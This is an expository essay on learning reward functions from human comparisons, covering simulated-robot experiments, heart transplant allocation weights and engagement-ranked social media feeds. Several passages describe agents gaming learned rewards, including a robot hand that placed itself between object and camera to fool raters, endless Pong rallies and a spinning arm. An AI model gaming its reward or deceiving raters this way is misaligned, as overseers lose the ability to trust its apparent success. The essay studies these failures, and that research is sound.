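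The backflip had no built-in reward to use as a benchmark. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons, and an agent in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them after about 1,300. The researchers made the comparisons for all three tasks themselves.

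OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the learned backflip with one trained on a hand-written reward. The staff spent two hours writing this reward, which multiplies the robot's backward rotation by a factor that depends on its height and movement. It worked, but they thought its backflip was much less elegant than the learned one, and learning the reward was quicker. This is one task, judged by eye by the people who developed the method, though the videos and the written reward are public.

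### How much of the behaviour people saw

People had to review "less than 1%" of the agent's behaviour according to the abstract in the published paper by Christiano and colleagues, but "about 0.1%" according to the DeepMind post and the abstract on the conference website.

The paper's other figures allow a rough check of how much of the training people saw. In the Atari experiments, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps of training. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips last 45 minutes, and OpenAI put the robot's total experience at about 70 hours, so people saw about 1.1% of it. For staying level with other cars in Enduro, the share was at least 1.6%. The 0.1% figure may be right for other tasks, but "less than 1%" is the better summary.

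The human labour was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run.

### Why people had to keep answering

Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they simplified the process by collecting all the comparisons first, fitting the reward model once and then training the agent. They used synthetic answers for this test. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

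An untrained agent misses nearly every ball. Clips of its play presumably show many lost points and few won ones, so the reward model can learn that missing is bad but learns little about winning. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that were not in the compared clips, such as long rallies. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model then has to extrapolate, and if it predicts too high a reward, the agent learns to seek out those situations. If people keep comparing clips during training, they can see when the agent prolongs rallies endlessly and prefer other clips.

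This remedy relies on people noticing what is wrong. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped raters judge depth. Collecting more comparisons without the lines might have made the problem worse, because raters were rewarding the trick.

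People also can't compare behaviour that the agent never produces. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that comparisons alone led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires a long series of correct moves before anything good happens. They solved this by first training the agent to imitate a human player, then using comparisons to improve on the imitation. Across nine games, this typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, mainly by helping on games that are hard to explore. In Enduro, where the human played relatively poorly, the demonstrations hurt performance.

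### Rewards that fit every answer

Collecting more comparisons can correct many errors, but some differences between rewards would remain even with infinite data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out when this is a problem. Let R* be the true reward, f(R) the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) whatever the designer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. With enough data, a learner will find some reward R′ that produces the same data as R*, but it may not be R* itself. This is harmless if, for every such reward,

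f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*).

In other words, the designer doesn't need to find the true reward if all the remaining candidates lead to the same policy.

Whether comparisons are more useful than demonstrations depends on how the designer will use the reward. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens the left or the right door with equal probability. One reward gives 4 points for the left door and 0 for the right, while another gives 2 points for each. Both average 2 points per press, so a demonstration by an expert who presses the button fits both equally well, and the difference doesn't matter as long as the button works this way. If somebody rewires it to always open the right door, pressing it is worth 0 points under the first reward and 2 under the second. Comparing a clip of the left door with a clip of the right door would have revealed this difference.

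Comparisons can also fail to show which choice an agent should make. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 points and winning a prize. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse. But with either prize, anyone who compares clips of the outcomes will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. Even unlimited comparisons of these clips by a perfectly consistent rater would not reveal whether the agent should gamble.

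A less consistent rater reveals more. Suppose 10 points in this example count as one unit of reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. The rater then prefers winning to the safe option 75% of the time if the prize is 11 points and 71% of the time if it is 9. With enough answers, a reward model can learn the difference. The designer could also ask the rater directly whether she would take the gamble.

Knox and colleagues also had trouble with the added constant. It can change the best policy when episodes vary in length, but comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal it. In their grid-world tasks, rewards learned in the standard way performed catastrophically without a workaround. Many researchers avoid the problem by making every episode the same length, but real tasks often end when the agent succeeds, so episode lengths vary.

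### Separating goals from mistakes

A person's choices depend on what she wants and on how well she pursues it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observing her behaviour is not enough to tell the two apart.

A rater who always picks the clip in which the robot stays upright may want it to stay upright and be choosing correctly. She may instead want it to fall over and be choosing the wrong clip every time, or she may not care and pick upright robots out of habit. All three explanations predict the same answers, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do in such cases, doesn't help either. The second is hardly more complicated than the first, since it only reverses both the goal and the way she chooses, and the third doesn't need a goal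 at all.

We can rule out the second and third explanations if we assume that someone asked to pick the better clip usually picks the one she thinks is better. Christiano and colleagues made a version of this assumption when they allowed for random answers 10% of the time. The assumption is modest, and it seems reasonable when people are judging a backflip.

The reply is weaker when people make the same mistake repeatedly. The raters who were fooled by the robot hand were sincere and mostly consistent, so under a model that treats errors as random, their comparisons would imply that they wanted the hand in front of the camera. A designer needs to know something about what mistakes people make in the task, and must learn it from a source other than the comparisons. Skalse and colleagues note that researchers commonly add assumptions until only one reward fits the data. They prefer to work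 out which rewards remain under the assumptions a designer is willing to make.

### What people judge in a clip

The standard formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward collected in it, which Knox and colleagues call its *partial return*. They propose that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done.

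For example, an agent might lose 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. If one clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal and the other shows it taking two steps away, both clips have a partial return of −2. The standard formula therefore predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, although almost everyone would prefer the first.

For tasks without random effects, the regret of a clip is

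regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V is the highest total reward the agent can still collect from a given position. At the start, V is −5. After two steps towards the goal it is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away it is −7, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If we put minus the regret into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 98%.

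Knox and colleagues prove that infinitely many comparisons made by this rule would always be enough to identify the best policies, even if the rater never made an error. This is because the best behaviour has zero regret and all other behaviour has more, so the top-ranked clips are exactly the ones the agent should imitate.

To find out how real people judge clips, the researchers recruited workers online and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and most other moves cost a dollar or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

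| Model of people's choices | Average log loss on new answers |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted people's answers better than the partial return model, but neither predicted them very well. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin flip. When the researchers split the data into small sets and learned a reward from each, the regret model more often led to a van that drove nearly optimally. With large sets, both models always did.

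The instructions may affect which rule people follow. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only events they could see in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, which amounts to asking for partial return. Knox and colleagues gave no such instruction, and they suspect that training or question design can lead people to follow either rule. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is doubtful for a complicated task. It is harder to use, because computing regret requires finding the best policy for each reward under consideration. Knox and colleagues used an approximation.

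### Accurate predictions and useless robots

A natural way to test a reward model is on comparisons it has not seen. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show that a model can pass this test easily and still train a useless robot. In their three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they generated 52,326 synthetic comparisons from a known reward, fitted a reward model to them and used that model to train a robot.

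| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In each task, the learned reward gave the failing robot a higher score than it gave the robot trained on the true reward, so the failures came from the learned reward and not from poor training of the policies.

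In the feeding task, the true reward rises as the spoon gets closer to the mouth. Nearly all the clips showed the spoon approaching from the front, where moving closer to the mouth also means moving further back, and the reward model learned to reward moving further back. A spoon 10 cm behind the mouth therefore scored higher than a spoon in the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, successful clips happened to contain slightly faster joint movements, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The robot earned this bonus by folding its arm and spinning.

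Testing the reward model on new comparisons didn't reveal these faults because the new clips came from the same source as the old ones. Training the robot then produced behaviour unlike anything in the clips. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading measurement was the position of the spoon, which the reward model needed. Leaving out relevant information was worse. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot spilled it while bringing the spoon to the mouth, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward, also without information about the food, still succeeded 99% of the time.

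Errors in the answers also made the robots perform worse, while accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. With limited data, mistakes mostly add noise. In the gamble example, an inconsistent rater revealed more than a consistent one, but that result requires a very large number of answers and errors that follow the assumed formula.

Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training the robot, the same arrangement that failed in Pong. Asking for more comparisons during training would probably have revealed the spinning arm. They recommend this approach, though they tested it only briefly.

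### Training a new agent on the finished reward

Comparisons during training keep the reward model accurate for the agent learning from it, but may not make it accurate for other agents. McKinney, Duan and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing a reward model at the end of training and using it to train a new agent from scratch. Ibarz and colleagues had done the same on Atari games, but only as a small part of their study.

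In a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of synthetic comparisons. With more training it ran better, but new agents trained on its finished reward model ran worse. This is probably because a well-trained agent behaves well most of the time, so most comparisons are between two good clips. The reward model learns to distinguish good running from very good running, but has little data on how to get from flailing to running, which a new agent has to learn first. The Pong agents had the opposite problem, a reward model trained only on bad play.

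In a second task, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely left that room, so the reward model had few examples from the other room and sometimes gave high scores to places there. Some new agents found those places and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models solved the problem in this task, since the five rarely made the same error. Averaging barely affected the original agents, so evaluating them alone would not have shown the difference.

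Someone who needs only one agent for one environment can keep the agent and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this but argue that the method has then learned a policy, not a reward. The distinction matters to a designer who hopes to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or a different robot. McKinney and colleagues used very simple tasks, and they caution that averaging may help less in harder ones.

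All these experiments took place in games and simulations, where practice takes little time. The 70 hours that Hopper needed to learn its backflip passed much faster than real time, while a physical robot would have to practice for the full 70 hours. Knox and colleagues considered language models to be arguably the most influential use of rewards learned from comparisons. Language models can produce text for raters to compare without practicing in the physical world.

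## Heart transplants: weights for an allocation policy learned from people

The reward models for simulated robots had to learn which features of a clip mattered, and some got them wrong. Learning from comparisons is easier when the designers already know which outcomes matter and need to learn only their relative importance. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to allocating heart transplants in the United States.

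Donor hearts are scarce, so someone has to rank the waiting patients each time one becomes available. The current rules for adults combine six levels of urgency with blood type and distance, which gives 68 tiers. Medical experts wrote these rules by hand. Zilberstein and colleagues wanted a computer to find a better policy, and for that they needed a function that scores policies. With advice from clinicians, they chose six outcomes, such as the years of life gained per heart and the share of waiting patients who survive a year. They put each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumed that a policy's value is a weighted sum:

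u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

where the x's are the outcomes and the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The researchers therefore wrote most of the objective themselves. People's comparisons supplied only the weights, which amount to five numbers, since the sixth follows from the others.

### Comparing patients or comparing policies

In earlier projects on kidney allocation, researchers asked people which of two patients should get the organ. For lungs, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US allocation policy, showed participants pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, and asked which mattered more for ranking a patient if all else were equal. OPTN (2020) reported the results of one such exercise, and OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) notes that the answers "can help inform" the weights. According to the United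 Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the committee also had a model of the preferences implied by the old rules, which analysts had inferred from thousands of past allocations.

The resulting score for each patient was again a weighted sum. According to slides from the Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021), expected survival on the waiting list and expected survival after a transplant each account for 25% of the points.

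Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, object that such questions confuse means with ends. For example, a patient with blood type AB can accept a heart from a donor of any type, while a patient with type O needs a type O heart. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) suggests that a policy should sometimes favour the type O patient, because the AB patient will be easier to match later. Someone who has to say whether blood type matters more than urgency can't answer well without predicting which donors and patients will arrive. A computer can do that better, once people have told it what they want the whole system to achieve.

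Anagnostides and colleagues also criticise the phrase "all else equal", because attributes are often correlated. For instance, the most urgent patients may die sooner after surgery.

There is still a good case for asking people about patients, because some values concern what a person deserves, and no total of outcomes will capture them. In one tentative survey on hearts, people gave 13.9% of the weight to whether a patient had previously been a living donor. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that this weight should apparently be zero for a fixed group of patients, though a positive weight might encourage donation. But a respondent may think that someone who gave away a kidney should get priority, and none of the six outcomes would let her express this.

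A patient score is also easier to explain. OPTN's *Ethical considerations of continuous distribution in organ allocation* points out that the score shows how the attributes weigh against each other. The lung score is in use, whereas the outcome-level method has so far run only in simulation. A review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), reports that early analyses of the lung system found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. These improvements may have little to do with the weights, because the new system also removed rigid boundaries between groups of patients.

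Either kind of question gives people a reason to answer strategically. Anagnostides and colleagues expect staff at a small rural hospital to favour sharing organs over longer distances, since their patients would benefit. Distance is one of the six outcomes for hearts, so the same staff could also understate its importance when asked about hearts.

### How an answer cuts away possible weights

Suppose only two outcomes matter, the years of life gained per heart (on a scale from 5 to 22 years) and the one-year survival of patients still waiting (from 50% to 100%). Let w be the weight on life-years, so that 1 − w is the weight on survival. Policy A gains 18.6 years per heart and has 80% survival, which gives scaled values of 0.8 and 0.6. Policy B gains 15.2 years and has 90% survival, which gives 0.6 and 0.8. A participant should prefer A when

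0.8w + 0.6(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w), which means w > 0.5.

If she picks A, the software discards every weight below 0.5. It then asks a question that splits what is left.

| First policy | Second policy | She prefers | w must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.6 years, 80% | 15.2 years, 90% | The first | 0.5 and 1 |
| 22 years, 50% | 18.6 years, 80% | The second | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 20.4 years, 71% | 18.6 years, 80% | The first | 0.625 and 0.75 |

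With two outcomes, the search is much like the one for the hospital's cost ratio. With three, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer cuts off a piece along a straight line. With six, they form a five-dimensional shape, and the software looks for a point near the middle of what remains after the cuts. It then makes up two policies that would be equally good under the weights at that point but differ in the direction where the weights are least certain. If the participant answers "too close to call", the software keeps only a thin slice around the cut. It also leaves a small margin at every cut in case she makes a mistake.

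This is fast but can stall, so after 30 questions the software switches to a slower method that is guaranteed to finish. It covers the possible weightings with millions of closely spaced candidates, has the participant rank a small sample through further comparisons, and discards every candidate that her ranking rules out. If her answers follow a weighted sum and contain no errors, the final weights are sure to be close to hers.

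How well the weights can be learned depends heavily on which questions people are asked. A thousand comparisons in which one policy is better on both outcomes would give no information about w. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) proved in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that software can recover the weights efficiently if it picks the questions, but can't in general do so from comparisons it didn't choose, even if everyone answers perfectly. Such data may still be enough to predict similar comparisons, but a designer who wants to optimise a policy needs the weights themselves, because optimisation can lead to policies unlike any in the data.

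### Why somebody has to write the form

Scoring policies with a weighted sum is a strong assumption. It means going from 6 to 7 life-years per heart is worth as much as going from 20 to 21. It also cannot represent the preferences of a person who would reject any policy under which fewer than 60% of waiting patients survive, whatever its other merits.

Zilberstein and colleagues give a proof to justify making some assumption of this kind. They allow people any preferences, provided that improving an outcome never makes a policy worse. Suppose two people each have a private list of acceptable combinations. Each combination requires high values on a particular half of the outcomes, and the software has to find a policy that both people accept, if there is one. Learning that a person rejects one combination reveals nothing about the others, so in the worst case the software must ask about a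 large share of them, however it chooses its questions. The number of combinations grows exponentially, from 20 with six outcomes to 184,756 with twenty.

The proof is about what happens as the number of outcomes grows, and asking about 20 combinations would be feasible. It also doesn't show that the function has to be a weighted sum. Designers could allow for minimum standards or diminishing returns, but they would need to ask more questions, and the proof doesn't show how many more. They still have to write down some form for the function before they can learn anything from a reasonable number of answers.

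### What 26 people answered

The researchers sent their survey to members of academic communities, and 26 people finished it. Another 22 gave up after about eight questions on average, and the researchers left them out. Those who finished answered an average of 39.8 questions, ranging from 17 to 74. The last column of the table uses the scales to convert the average weights into trade-offs.

| Outcome | Scale, worst to best | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Worth about as much as one life-year per heart |
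|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 | 1 year |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 4 percentage points |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 11 points |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 15 points |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 13 points |
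| Average distance a heart travels | 1,000 to 0 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 | 540 miles |

To test the weights, Zilberstein and colleagues asked each person ten more random questions. Each person's own weights predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80.0% after removing the 12 answers of "too close to call", compared with about half for a coin flip.

People aren't perfectly consistent, so no model could have reached 100%. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial choices, participants departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. Models fitted to different sessions with the same person agreed on only about 80–85% of all possible comparisons. The questions were about patients, not policies, but the results suggest that 80% is a respectable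 score.

Zilberstein and colleagues also report 93.6% accuracy when they exclude the near-ties and count any prediction off by at most 0.1 as correct. That margin is too generous, because the two best practical policies in their simulation differ by only 0.011 on the same scale.

The researchers then tested whether language models, which can use preferences that don't fit a weighted sum, could predict people's choices better. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. Three language models, at least two of them small, read each person's answers and explanations and predicted the ten test answers. The models got between 64.6% and 73.1% right, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. Even with the weighted sum's prediction as a hint, the best model got only 79.2% right, less than the weighted sum alone.

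This mildly supports the weighted sum. The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers out of 130, and a weak predictor can miss a real pattern. Predicting everyone's answers from the average weights, or from equal weights, would have been a more useful comparison. Zilberstein and colleagues don't report either, so it is hard to tell how much the personal weights contributed.

### From weights to a policy

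The researchers next averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a policy on the result. A program with data on every later arrival used transplant records from January to March 2019 to work out which patient should have received each heart. A neural network then learned to imitate these choices without the data on later arrivals. Its score for a patient is the predicted number of life-years gained plus a correction for the other five outcomes.

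They tested the policy on the records from April to December 2019, comparing it with the current rules and with a simple policy that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life-years. The "hindsight optimum" is again the allocation computed by a program given full information about the future.

| Result | Current rules | Life-years alone | Learned weights | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
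| Life-years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Value under the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
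| Share of the hindsight optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The learned weights raise the score from 0.66 under the current rules to 0.95, but a policy with life-years as its only written goal already reaches 0.92. About 91% of the improvement over the current rules comes from life-years, a goal a designer could have chosen without asking anyone. The learned weights mostly add fairness. Compared with the life-years policy, they raise the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for patients from poor communities and by 3.3 points for patients who are hard to match, but lose about a tenth of a life-year per heart, which many people would consider a good trade.

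Survival on the waiting list had the second-largest weight, but the answers about it hardly mattered because it is about 87% under every policy. The order of the four policies doesn't depend on the participants' answers either, since equal weights for all six outcomes produce the same order. Zilberstein and colleagues could have trained another policy on equal weights, or on a committee's best guess, to find out how much the survey helped.

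The 0.66 is also a harsh way to judge the current rules, because the people who wrote them never tried to maximise this function, as Zilberstein and colleagues say. The figure also depends on where each scale starts, since a learned reward has no natural zero. If the survival scale started at 87% instead of 50%, with each percentage point worth the same as before, the three shares would be 0.39, 0.86 and 0.90. It is fairer to measure how much of the gap between the current rules and the optimum each policy closes. Life-years alone closes 77% of it, and the learned weights close 84%.

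The life-years are predictions, because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. Both new policies favour patients with high predictions, so they will tend to pick patients whose predictions are too high, and a simulation that relies on such predictions counts the excess as life-years gained. The researchers also fitted the prediction models to records from 1987 to 2022, which include the test months. The real advantage over the current rules is probably smaller than it looks, though a gap of more than five years per heart could shrink a lot without disappearing.

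Hospitals would also respond to a new policy. In 2018, new rules gave high priority to patients with a balloon pump, a device that supports a failing heart. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the share of patients who received one before their transplant then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. They acknowledge that some doctors may have been making up for a crude rule, but a simulation based on old records can't show how doctors would adapt to the next rule.

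### Whose weights?

Of the 26 participants, 14 had doctorates and 15 lived in the US Northeast. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that 26 is about the number of large transplant centres in the country, but the participants didn't represent those centres. The published demographics also don't show whether any participants were transplant patients, donors' relatives or surgeons. The study shows that the method works with academics who agreed to take part, but its weights shouldn't decide who gets a heart.

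Even with a larger and more varied survey, we would still have to decide how to combine the answers. Hard-to-match patients received an average weight of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Weights can't be negative, so a spread this wide means that a few people cared a great deal and most cared little. For example, if nine people choose 0.05 and one chooses 0.55, the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.16, but nobody chose 0.10.

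Zilberstein and colleagues justify averaging the participants' weights on the grounds that it maximises their total utility. This requires everyone's utility to be on the same scale, so the researchers gave each person's weights the same overall size. Comparisons can't show whether one person cares more than another about how hearts are allocated. Averaging also gives participants a reason to exaggerate, since someone who wants the group to put more weight on distance can answer as if nothing else mattered.

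The researchers mention other ways to combine weights, including rules that give people less reason to exaggerate. They could try these rules without asking participants new questions because they estimated each person's weights separately. Reward models trained on pooled ratings usually don't include such individual estimates. The researchers could also train a policy on each participant's weights and see how often the 26 policies would give the same heart to different patients.

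## Social media feeds: ranking by clicks or by what users say they want

Engineers who build social media feeds usually set the weights themselves, instead of working them out from people's answers as the heart transplant researchers did. They apply these weights to predictions of what each user will do. A user of X or Facebook could see far more posts than she has time to read, so the platform ranks them by predicted *engagement*, which covers clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time.

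In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and spending at least two minutes on it (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). A simple way to combine such predictions is to multiply the probability of each action by a weight and add up the results. The table shows this calculation for two posts, with invented numbers.

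| Action | Weight | Friend's marathon photo | Politician's insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10% | 3% |
| Repost | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 20 | 1% | 5% |
| Score | | 0.34 | 1.05 |

The insult goes to the top of the feed, and replies account for 1.00 of its 1.05 points. The photo would come first if the weight on replies were below 2.25. A model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, and they may be very accurate, but the weights are a written objective that better predictions can't correct.

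Platforms can also defend this score as a measure of what people want. Economists call the preferences they infer from people's choices *revealed preferences*, and those that people report when asked *stated preferences*. Behaviour is plentiful and easy to record. *BPR* (2012), a paper on recommendation methods, points out that websites track clicks, viewing times and purchases automatically, so users don't have to describe their tastes. Behaviour is also hard for an ordinary user to fake, since someone who wants to appear fond of documentaries would have to watch them. In Twitter's tests, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed.

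Platforms also have a commercial reason to rank by engagement. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) notes that most platforms earn the vast majority of their revenue from advertising, which depends on people viewing or clicking on ads. Engagement is therefore close to what the company wants, whether or not it reflects what users want, much as predicted cost was close to what insurers wanted.

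### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues tested the claim that engagement reveals preference by asking users about the posts that Twitter had picked for them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

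The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological feed.

| What participants rated | Difference in the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of opponents after reading | −0.17 |
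| Reader's view of own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, so the ranking carried some information about what they wanted. But they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in a chronological feed. Participants reported that the engagement feed made them feel both happier and angrier. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back.

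The comparison with accounts people follow matters because a user might have chosen to follow angry people. But past engagement rankings may have influenced whom participants followed, and the study captured each feed at only a few moments. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from what people said they wanted. For each person, they scored roughly twenty tweets, giving a tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more like it. The ten tweets with the highest scores made up the feed, which was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed.

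The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common as before. Asking people what they want can therefore make a feed more pleasant but show them less of what the other side thinks. The researchers found no significant difference between this feed and the engagement feed in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

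That result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. Readers might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been more of them. Many tweets also tied because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility without showing people more from their own side. This improved version combined a learned preference with a written rule.

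### Replies as a sign of interest

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter). The researchers compared posts with the personal values each user had reported in a questionnaire. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

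People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to argue. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet seemed to have an outsized effect on the ranking. The study was observational, and the researchers couldn't change X's weights to test this.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave their explanation some support. He said that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" and that X had recently multiplied their influence by 15 for posts by friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the example above, the same change would raise the friend's photo from 0.34 points to 3.14, well ahead of the insult. Bier's figure still needs independent confirmation, but X didn't need a survey to make the change he describes, because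 somebody noticed that a reply meant different things in different places and rewrote the weight.

### How a feed can hold people while they value it less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform could produce a disappointing feed even if its only aim were to make users happy, not to earn advertising revenue. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping somebody will take them away.

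The model divides a user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, with probability p, moves straight on to the next one. The considered self looks ahead. After each item, it is still interested with probability q, and while it is interested, an item is worth v on average. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

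A visit has two stages. The first lasts until the considered self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user would then like to leave but keeps scrolling until the impulse fails, for another p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives

average items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The considered self decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the value would be negative. With q = 0.9, v = 2 and W = 1, the first stage lasts 10 items and is worth 10 × (2 − 1) = 10. The table shows what happens for these values as the impulse to continue gets stronger.

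| Probability p of scrolling on by impulse | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (stays away) |

A platform that measures only session length will see steady progress until the user suddenly quits. This happens when p reaches 10/11, where a visit lasts 20 items and is worth nothing. If the platform had instead kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.95 with more interesting posts, visits would also have lasted 20 items, but each would have been worth 20, a difference that session length doesn't show.

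Some impulsive appeal may still improve a feed, because posts that are hard to resist may also be better. Suppose an item's average value rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. The value of a visit then climbs from 10 to about 14.7 at p = 0.68, before falling to zero at about p = 0.95, where engagement peaks. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value only up to p = 0.68.

Session length can also be a misleading measure when users aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching longer than one short video that answers her question, but leave her worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best feed, it either appeals more to impulse or holds the user's interest longer with less value per item.

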